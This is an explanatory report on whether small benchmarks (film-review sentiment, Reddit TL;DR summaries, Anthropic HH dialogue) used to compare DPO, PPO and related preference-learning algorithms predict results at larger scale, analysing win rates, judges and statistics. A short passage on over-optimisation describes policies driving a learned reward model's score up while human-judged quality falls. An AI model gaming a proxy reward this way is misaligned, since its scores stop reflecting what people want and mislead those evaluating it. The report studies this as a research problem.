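# External validity of the small tests used to compare preference-learning algorithms

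## What are the three tests, and what would it mean for their results to carry over?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. To make a chatbot, a developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then uses comparisons between answers to move it towards the ones people like. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one more stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which takes a growing share of the computing power at the leading companies.

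Several algorithms can do the comparison stage. The two best known are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and evaluated it on three small tests: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising Reddit posts, and answering single queries from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. Developers want to know how an algorithm will do on a hard task, with a large model, and on behaviour that matters for safety. The tests are easy-to-run substitutes for measuring this directly, and they have external validity if their results carry over to those conditions. Judging whether they do requires a rough understanding of how the algorithms work.

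### From preference pairs to an objective

Preference-learning algorithms learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one of which a person (or another model) has marked as better. By convention, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. One reason to use pairs rather than marks out of ten is that people struggle to give consistent absolute marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute marks in artificial tasks.

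The usual way to get from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

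If two answers have the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which maximises the modelled probability of the recorded choices.

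The model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$, should then produce answers with high scores. It should also stay near its starting point, a frozen copy called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective combines the two aims:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

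The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this change.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. At first people liked the summaries better, but then quality fell while the predicted score kept rising. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is called over-optimisation.

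### How PPO and DPO pursue it

PPO works on the objective by trial and error, in a loop:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the training code subtracts the penalty $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onwards. The surplus or shortfall against that estimate is the advantage, $A$, of the token at that point (a token is a word or piece of a word).
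4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within limits.
5. After a few such updates the policy writes fresh answers.

The limits in step 4 are what distinguish PPO from simpler reinforcement-learning methods. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximises

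$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ inside the stated range. Once a good token has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, a further increase earns nothing, so one lucky batch cannot drag the policy far. All this machinery is heavy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once under PPO, against two under DPO.

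DPO gets rid of the loop by means of some algebra. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

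$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

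Here $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$. The policy and the reference model give the whole answer $y$ the probabilities $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, respectively. The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ is positive when the policy's probability is higher than the reference model's. The function $\sigma$ is the one from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ is the same penalty on drift as before.

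Each training step computes the probability of both answers under the policy and the reference, forms the two log-ratios, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the winner's log-ratio relative to the loser's. At the start of training the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied probability of the recorded choice is 50%. If the log-ratio later reaches $+5$ for the winner and $-5$ for the loser, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket equals 1 and the implied probability rises to 73%. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest weight in the update.

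In theory, then, the two methods have the same optimum, but they learn from different data. DPO is offline, so it learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by another model, and not from what the policy would write now. PPO is online and learns from the policy's current output. The math doesn't determine which method gets closer to the optimum when data is limited, reward models are imperfect and training stops before reaching it, so people run tests.

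### The three tests

The versions in general use are those of Rafailov and colleagues, who assembled them from earlier work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | IMDb sentiment | TL;DR | HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | First 2 to 8 tokens of a film review | A Reddit post | A user's query |
| Wanted answer | A positive continuation | A short summary | A helpful reply |
| Source of labels | A sentiment classifier | Paid labellers | Crowdworkers |
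| Model | GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) | GPT-J (6 billion) | Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion) |
| Baseline | None; methods compared at equal KL | The poster's own summary | The preferred reply in the dataset |
| Score | Average reward from the classifier | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |

The sentiment test is the most artificial of the three and the best controlled. An SFT model writes four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, which gives six pairs per opening. In each pair, the continuation that a sentiment classifier rates as more positive is labeled as preferred. Since the classifier is the true reward by construction, an experimenter can measure exactly how much reward a method obtains at each level of KL divergence, without a separate judge. The result is a curve rather than a single number because high reward is less desirable when the model has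 drifted far from the SFT model.

The idea goes back to Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, who used passages from novels instead of film reviews and a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews as a mock labeller. They also trained a model on the choices of people asked to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation. Human labellers preferred this model to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases. Even for something as simple as cheerfulness, a classifier's score is the "true" reward only because the experimenters define it that way.

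TL;DR is named after the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users put before summaries of their own posts. Ziegler and colleagues also worked on this data. Labellers preferred their model's summaries to the human ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so labellers in a hurry rewarded copying.

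Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, rebuilt the test with that failure in mind. They trained their labellers closely, until the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time). They cut about three million posts down to 123,169 and kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length. They chose Reddit over the more usual news articles because a program that copies the first three sentences of a news article is hard to beat. They scored models by the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's summary to the poster's. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO reached 61%, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. They released 64,832 comparisons, which the present test uses as training data, changing only the judge from people to OpenAI's GPT-4.

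The dialogue test comes from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The collection is usually counted as about 170,000 comparisons, though the paper's figures add up to 162,000, and roughly a quarter of them concern harm. The labels are noisy, with workers and Anthropic's researchers agreeing on only about 63% of comparisons.

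HH is much narrower as a test for algorithms than as a dataset. Evaluation uses only conversations with a single exchange. No SFT model was available for this data, so Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies to make a reference model. They ask GPT-4 which response is more helpful, so the score does not measure harmlessness, although the training data includes it.

Small laboratories took to these tests because they could run them with limited money and computing power. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, needed thousands of hours of labellers' time, and about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Lambert says open research groups cannot afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. A university group could run the whole experiment because the comparisons were free to download, the model had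 only a few billion parameters, the answers were a few sentences long, GPT-4 replaced paid judges, and DPO used two models where PPO used four. PPO also became more accessible when *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) openly reproduced OpenAI's TL;DR work on Pythia models of several sizes. Shared data also makes papers look comparable, but Lambert warns that published results in this field are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings.

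### What "carrying over" means

An experiment has internal validity to the degree that it supports its conclusion about the conditions it tested. If DPO beats PPO on TL;DR because someone tuned DPO carefully and PPO carelessly, the comparison has low internal validity. External validity is the degree to which a result holds under other conditions, and even a flawless experiment can lack it. Most of the confusion about small tests comes from asking whether "the result" carries over without saying which result.

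At least three different claims might carry over from a small test. The first is that a method helps at all, meaning that the trained model is better than the model it started from. A company deciding whether to use preference learning needs only this claim. The second is that one method beats another, which a company choosing an algorithm needs to know. The third, and most demanding, is that one method beats another by a certain margin. A company that already uses a cheap method needs to know the margin to decide whether a more expensive one is worth the money. The margin is also the least likely of the three to carry over, because a win rate depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a professional editor's summaries instead of Reddit users' summaries, every win rate would drop, even though the models were the same.

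An invented example shows how one claim can hold while another fails. Methods A and B both start from an SFT model that wins 40% of comparisons against the baseline answers. On TL;DR, with a small model, A raises this to 60% and B to 55%. On long conversations, with a model thirty times larger and a new baseline, the SFT model again wins 40%, but A reaches 52% and B 58%. Both methods still improve on the SFT model, but B now has the higher win rate.

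| Win rate (invented) | SFT model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, TL;DR | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| Large model, long conversations | 40% | 52% | 58% |

Both methods help in the small test and at scale, so a paper on either could truthfully report that its gains held up. But a developer who chose A based on the small test would end up with the worse method at scale and lose six points. This is a ranking inversion, and it can happen without a mistake in either experiment. Perhaps A learns more from a small, clean dataset and then levels off, while B needs varied answers to learn from.

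Two rankings can agree closely overall and still disagree about which method is best, which is what most developers care about. If the top two of ten methods swap places and the rest keep theirs, the Spearman rank correlation is still 0.99.

Between the small test and the place where the answer matters, four things can change, and a claim may fail at any of them.

A change of task is the most obvious difference that could stop a result from carrying over. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO with two kinds of reward model, one trained on labels for a fixed batch of answers from the original model and the other on labels that people kept adding as the policy changed. On sentiment, the easier task, people were evenly split between the two resulting policies. On TL;DR, the harder one, they preferred the policy with the refreshed labels 64% of the time according to the paper's table of results, or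 71% according to its text. The team caution that training runs varied a good deal and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

Even the modest claim that training helps may not hold at every model size. When Bai and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the HH data, the smaller ones got worse at standard language benchmarks, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at them when given no worked examples. The researchers warned in a footnote that naively extrapolating from small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

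The judge may change too, from people to a model or from one group of people to another. Stiennon and colleagues tested their largest policy-sized reward model on summaries that labellers had improved by shortening them. The reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. An algorithm whose models tend to write too much will therefore look better when the reward model is the judge than when people are.

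Finally, the behaviour measured may differ from the behaviour of interest, as when someone measures helpfulness but cares about harm. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one of these did much worse than chance on the other, because the most obliging reply to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. So a higher helpfulness score is not evidence of safety, and in some cases may be evidence against it.

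These changes usually happen together. Moving from the sentiment test to HH dialogue changes the task, the model and the source of the score, so if two algorithms swap ranks between them, the swap alone doesn't show which change caused it. Moving from either test to a commercial assistant changes all four.

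## What did the experiment that set the pattern show?

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) listed their paper as one of two runners-up for outstanding paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers then copied its experiments, often down to the model and the settings, so the strengths and weaknesses of the original design affect later studies too.

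### Sentiment, with the true reward in hand

For the sentiment test, the team trained GPT-2-large 22 times. They used DPO, PPO, further supervised training on the winning answers alone, and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser without DPO's weighting of pairs. To vary how far the policy could drift, they set $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence to 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO. Every 100 training steps, they measured average reward and KL divergence on test prompts and added the result to the plot.

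DPO got more reward than PPO for the same drift across the whole plot. The team also ran PPO on the sentiment classifier's own scores, so that errors in a learned reward model could not lower its results. They tried this with an off-the-shelf PPO implementation and a modified one with normalised rewards and better-tuned settings, and DPO still got more reward than either at the same drift.

This is a striking result, but mainly for what it implies about the PPO runs. Let $\pi^*$ be the exact solution of the standard objective for the true reward and some $\beta$, and let $\pi$ be any other policy. By definition,

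$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the two policies have drifted equally far, the KL terms cancel and $\pi^*$ has at least as much reward. The exact solutions therefore give the highest reward possible at each KL, and PPO with the true reward optimises for those solutions. DPO had less information, since its labels recorded which of two continuations was more positive but not by how much. If DPO nevertheless got more reward at the same KL, PPO must have stopped short of its own optimum. The limits of GPT-2-large cannot explain this, because DPO reached a better policy by training the same network from the same starting point.

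Either PPO is hard to optimise in general or these particular runs were poorly set up. Rafailov and colleagues gave a reason to believe the first explanation. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels out of the DPO loss, also acts as a baseline in reinforcement learning, and without it the updates can be so noisy that training becomes unstable. PPO's value model can learn this baseline, but that is also a difficult optimisation problem. The 22 runs can't show which explanation is right. They include only one run per setting for each version of DPO and PPO, so they don't show how much a result would change on retraining. Later work with better-tuned PPO tested the second explanation.

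A less famous result from the unlikelihood runs bears directly on external validity. The method was usable in the sentiment comparison, but on TL;DR it produced "summaries" made up largely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The sentiment test alone would not have revealed this failure. The team dropped the method from the summary and dialogue experiments, remarking that it fails on more complex problems.

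### Summaries of Reddit posts and news

On TL;DR, the team trained the same GPT-J SFT model with DPO and with PPO, then had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the posters' own at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words; at 0 it always takes the most likely one. Both methods did best at or near temperature 0, where DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes N answers and a reward model picks one.

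Four points is a small gap. If the two win rates came from separate random samples of posts, each would need about 1,160 judgments before a gap of that size cleared the usual 95% threshold, though scoring both methods on the same posts could lower the number. On the other hand, the team say they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$ for DPO, so the gap may understate what DPO can do. (They did use 0.5 on this test and 0.1 as the default elsewhere, so somebody made a choice.)

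They then gave the two trained models news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. In GPT-4's instructions, they changed only "forum post" to "news article".

| Win rate against the reference summaries | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

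DPO still beat PPO on the new articles, and its lead grew from four points to ten. Both win rates fell steeply, but this is hard to interpret because the baseline changed too. The result counts somewhat in DPO's favour, since PPO had trained on additional Reddit prompts that DPO never used, and one might have expected them to help PPO generalise.

The news experiment is the closest the paper comes to testing external validity, but it applied two already trained models to a new task. A newspaper that wanted a summariser would collect comparisons of news summaries and train on those, and the experiment doesn't show which algorithm would then do better.

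### What people preferred

All these win rates depend on GPT-4's judgments, so the team also asked people to compare TL;DR summaries. Every comparison was against PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts. In the simple prompt, the team asked which summary better captured the important points. In the concise prompt, they added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

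| Wins against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |

The paper's table labels the bottom row "N respondents", which makes the study look much larger than it was. According to the appendix, the raters were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, and mostly computer scientists. For the DPO matchup, the team drew 150 pairs of summaries and assigned two raters to each, which should have produced 300 judgments. One volunteer did not respond in time, which left 275, and removing ties left 272. The 25 missing judgments are exactly one complete questionnaire, so each volunteer apparently worked on a single matchup, which would mean that the 58% comes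 from eleven people.

How uncertain is it? If all 272 judgments were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{272}} \approx 0.030$$

and the 95% interval would run from 52% to 64%. But most pairs had two raters, who agreed with each other 65% of the time, against the 51% that chance alone would produce. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the two judgments of a pair and widens the interval to roughly 51% to 65%. Treating the 150 pairs as the only independent observations gives 50% to 66%. Differences of taste among eleven raters would widen it again. People probably did prefer this DPO model to this PPO model, but the true rate could be anything from barely half to nearly two in three. None of these intervals allows for the chance that a second training run of either method would have turned out differently.

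GPT-4's verdict depended on the wording of the prompt. DPO won 47% of its comparisons with PPO under the simple prompt and 54% under the concise one, but in a sample of this size neither figure is distinguishable from an even split. The team noticed that under the simple prompt GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. That is a sensible criterion, although on the DPO matchup GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments slightly more often under the simple prompt (70% against 67%).

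People preferred the SFT model's summary to PPO's 43% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 52% from 122 judgments. The study therefore did not establish that people preferred PPO's summaries to those of the model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues had already shown that PPO can do much better with the same data. Their models and labellers were different, so the comparison is loose, but together with the sentiment result it suggests that the PPO baseline used to test DPO was weak.

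### Dialogue without a working PPO

The HH dialogue experiment had no meaningful PPO baseline. The team tested a public PPO model with about 6 billion parameters, from a well-known open-source project, rather than training their own. They could not find any prompt or temperature at which this model beat plain Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no preference training. This suggests a problem with the particular model or the way it was prompted, and is very weak evidence about PPO in general.

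As a substitute, they used best-of-128 sampling, which they called "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". They justified this by their TL;DR results and by the fact that both procedures seek a high score from the same reward model. The substitution is reasonable for a rough comparison but biased in an unknown direction. Choosing the best of 128 samples can shift the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\ln 128 - 127/128 \approx 3.9$, near the bottom of the range of 3 to 12 that the team had set for PPO on the sentiment test. PPO can move further, where it might find better answers or might over-optimise and do worse.

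DPO performed as well as best-of-128 or better, with far less computation per answer. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 rated above the dataset's preferred replies. These results are good evidence that DPO helps on this data, but the claim that it matches PPO in dialogue depends on using best-of-128 as a proxy for PPO.

The human study covered only summaries, so no human raters checked the dialogue results. The team published some of GPT-4's verdicts, including a mistaken one. When asked for seven plus two, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 ruled against DPO, choosing the dataset's preferred reply, "11", as the direct and accurate answer.

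Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They tested no model above 6 billion parameters and left models "orders of magnitude larger" to future work. They considered the news result only initial evidence about new kinds of input, and they warned that GPT-4's win rates depended on the prompt. They also noticed that DPO's win rate on HH dipped slightly late in training and asked whether this was over-optimisation. They were fairly careful in the abstract too, claiming that DPO beats PPO at controlling sentiment and "matches or improves" response quality on the other two tests. The design supports the claim that DPO works and needs little compute much better than it supports any ranking of DPO against a well-run PPO.

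### How later papers reused the tests

Researchers soon began using the tests to show that new methods beat DPO. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) added a term to the DPO loss that controls, token by token, the difference between how far the policy drifts on winning and losing answers. They used GPT-2-large and the same classifier for the sentiment test, used Pythia-2.8B for HH, and did not run TL;DR. Both versions of their method got more reward than DPO at the same KL.

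Zeng and colleagues' comparison was less even than the original, however. They ran DPO only at $\beta = 0.1$, where Rafailov and colleagues had tried four values, but ran one version of their own method at several settings of its additional parameter. A single $\beta$ gives only one path through training, and another value might have reached points that this path missed. Zeng and colleagues also went beyond the original tests by evaluating their HH-trained models on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as judge. One version of the new method again had a higher win rate there than DPO and PPO.

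*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced a method called EXO and tested it on all three tasks. EXO replaces the divergence that DPO implicitly minimises with one that concentrates on the most rewarded answers, and it outperformed both DPO and PPO on the usual plot of reward against KL. The paper also used best-of-128 sampling, but as an upper bound on what the SFT model can achieve, whereas the 2023 paper had used it to represent ordinary PPO. The researchers added a fourth test on a 6-billion-parameter model, using 83,000 human-labelled pairs based on real applications.

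Researchers were still using these tasks in 2026, although newer models were available. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the three tasks as common benchmarks and runs them on models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, smaller than most of those in the 2023 experiments. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) follows the original procedure on sentiment and HH with the original models, changing only the judge, to GPT-4.1. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) still includes GPT-2-large on film reviews and GPT-J on TL;DR, alongside newer models of up to 14 billion parameters.

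Later work also copies the settings. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes its learning rate, batch size and $\beta$ for Pythia-2.8B from the 2023 paper and describes the recommended $\beta$ values as "widely used and well tuned", although Rafailov and colleagues had said that they barely tuned $\beta$. The 2026 experiments test an add-on that steers training towards weights where small changes to the output layer have little effect. The baselines without the add-on are more interesting here because they compare DPO with two other offline methods, CPO and SLiC-HF, on the same model, with GPT-5-mini as judge.

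| Win rate | DPO | CPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, against the SFT model | 70.5% | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| TL;DR, against the SFT model | 84.2% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| HH, against the human-preferred answer | 56.4% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| TL;DR, against the human-preferred answer | 34.8% | 39.4% | 31.4% |

DPO's win rate on TL;DR is about 35%, far below the 61% of 2023, so the level of the win rate did not carry over to a smaller model, a different judge and different reference answers. The three methods rank in opposite orders on HH and TL;DR when measured against the SFT model (a rank correlation of -1), but in the same order when measured against the human-preferred answers (a rank correlation of 1). The trained models and the judge were the same throughout, so changing the baseline alone made this difference. Three methods are too few to support a general conclusion, since two random orderings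 of three items match one time in six.

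## Do the tests agree with one another, and can their scores be trusted?

If the same algorithms rank differently on TL;DR and HH, the two tests cannot both predict well how those algorithms would rank on a harder task or with a larger model. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared many more than three methods on both tests in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*.

The team, most of them at Google, used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They made an SFT model for each test and trained it further with each algorithm, in more than 3,500 runs. Every algorithm got the same amount of computing. The team tried up to three values for each of three settings, which they chose after talking to the methods' developers. On both tests the algorithms learned from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. On TL;DR the team also tried a rule-based reward, which combined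 word overlap with a human summary and a penalty on length. A judge then compared each algorithm's best model with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

The paper gives the number of algorithms as sixteen in the introduction and seventeen in the abstract, but its table of win rates has eighteen rows. An earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covered sixteen, so the team may have added methods without updating the text. Their DPO is an online version that collects new preferences during training, so its scores don't apply directly to the offline DPO of 2023. Most of the best runs used the lowest learning rate tested, so some methods might have done better at an even lower rate.

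The table gives win rates from two judges, both reward models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are the nine methods that did best on TL;DR:

| Win rate against the SFT model | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
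| DPO (online) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| GPO | 61% | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| DRO | 58% | 52% | 61% | 58% |
| RSO | 58% | 61% | 61% | 66% |

IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the winning and losing answers. When scored by the smaller judge, it tied for first place on TL;DR, but on HH it lost to the SFT model more often than it won. A developer who chose IPO for its TL;DR score would get a model that scores 19 points below DPO on HH. With the other joint winner, REINFORCE with a baseline (a simpler relative of PPO), the gap would be only 3 points. The abstract still lists IPO among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms.

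The paper reports no rank correlations between the tests, but they follow from its win rates, if tied methods share the average of their ranks:

| Spearman correlation between TL;DR and HH | 2B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| All eighteen methods | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| The nine best on TL;DR | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| The nine worst on TL;DR | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The eight best on HH | 0.90 | 0.90 |

TL;DR and HH rank the eighteen methods fairly similarly, largely because the same methods do badly on both. DQN, an older algorithm best known for learning to play video games, came last on each. Among the methods a developer might use, a high rank on TL;DR does little to predict the rank on HH.

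Some of this drop occurs because restricting the range of candidates lowers a correlation even when the underlying link between two tests stays the same. With the smaller judge, the eighteen TL;DR win rates run from 32% to 66%, so an error of a few points hardly changes the overall order. The best nine all lie between 58% and 66%, where the same error can reorder them. The worst nine cover 22 points, and their order carries over almost perfectly. The lower correlation among the best nine is still more relevant for choosing an algorithm, because a developer needs to distinguish between good methods.

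The correlation of 0.16 is also very imprecise. With only nine methods, its 95% interval is roughly -0.6 to 0.7, and leaving out IPO alone raises the correlation to 0.48. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because the methods that did well on HH kept nearly the same order on TL;DR. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from a few methods, chiefly IPO, GPO and best-of-N cloning, that did well on TL;DR and poorly on HH. On this evidence HH is the more demanding test, but dividing eighteen methods into groups after seeing the results will always produce some pattern.

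A poor choice of run could explain part of IPO's drop. The run that the team selected on HH had a learning rate ten times higher than the one on TL;DR, and IPO's own regularisation weight was zero instead of 0.5. This is a less likely explanation for the drop in GPO, a family of methods that includes IPO as a special case, because GPO had the same learning rate on both tests and still fell from 61% to 46%.

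### What 200 prompts can show

A win rate of 62% on 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.4 points, calculated as for the 2023 human study, so its 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. The interval for the gap between two methods extends nearly 10 points either way if each method faced its own random sample of prompts. The best nine methods on TL;DR differ by at most 8 points, so the test cannot distinguish any two of them at the usual threshold. The team chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A sample of that size gives roughly that chance if a method truly beats the SFT model 60% of the time, but telling two good methods apart takes many more prompts.

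Sampling error could account for the whole TL;DR ranking of these nine methods. Their win rates have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, about what nine equally good methods would show by luck. This is only a rough check, because testing every method on the same prompts would reduce the differences due to luck, and picking the top half of a longer list reduces the spread. On HH the same nine have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, which is much too large to be luck. IPO trails REINFORCE with a baseline by 16 points there, more than three standard errors. TL;DR may therefore barely separate good methods, so the low correlation doesn't show that it ranks them wrongly.

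*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) found even closer scores after carefully tuning DPO and seven other offline methods. On TL;DR, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o as judge, seven of the eight won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the eighth won 87.2%. With 500 samples per method, the sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the top seven.

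The same methods were easier to tell apart on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user queries, when they were used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on more varied data. Their win rates ranged from 13.5% to 21.5%, and the rank correlation with TL;DR was 0.06. APO-Zero, which ranked first on TL;DR, finished behind four other methods, including DPO. The model, training data and task all changed between the two experiments, so the near-zero correlation doesn't show which of them matters. But nearly every method won about 90% of the time on TL;DR, so those scores provide little information about how the methods would rank elsewhere.

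### A judge that is right 70% of the time

Adding prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct a judge's mistakes. Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70% and say only that this makes the results uncertain. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate how the judge's mistakes affect the results.

Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which people would prefer a method's answer to the SFT model's. Suppose that the judge is right 70% of the time whichever answer is better, and whichever method wrote it. It then records a win for 70% of the true wins and for 30% of the true losses:

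$$\text{observed win rate} = 0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p$$

A true win rate of 75% shows up as 60%, and a true gap of 10 points between two methods shrinks to 4. Errors of this kind pull every score towards 50% without changing the methods' ranking. However, they make sampling error more harmful, because an uncertainty of 7 points in the observed rate corresponds to 17 points in the true one.

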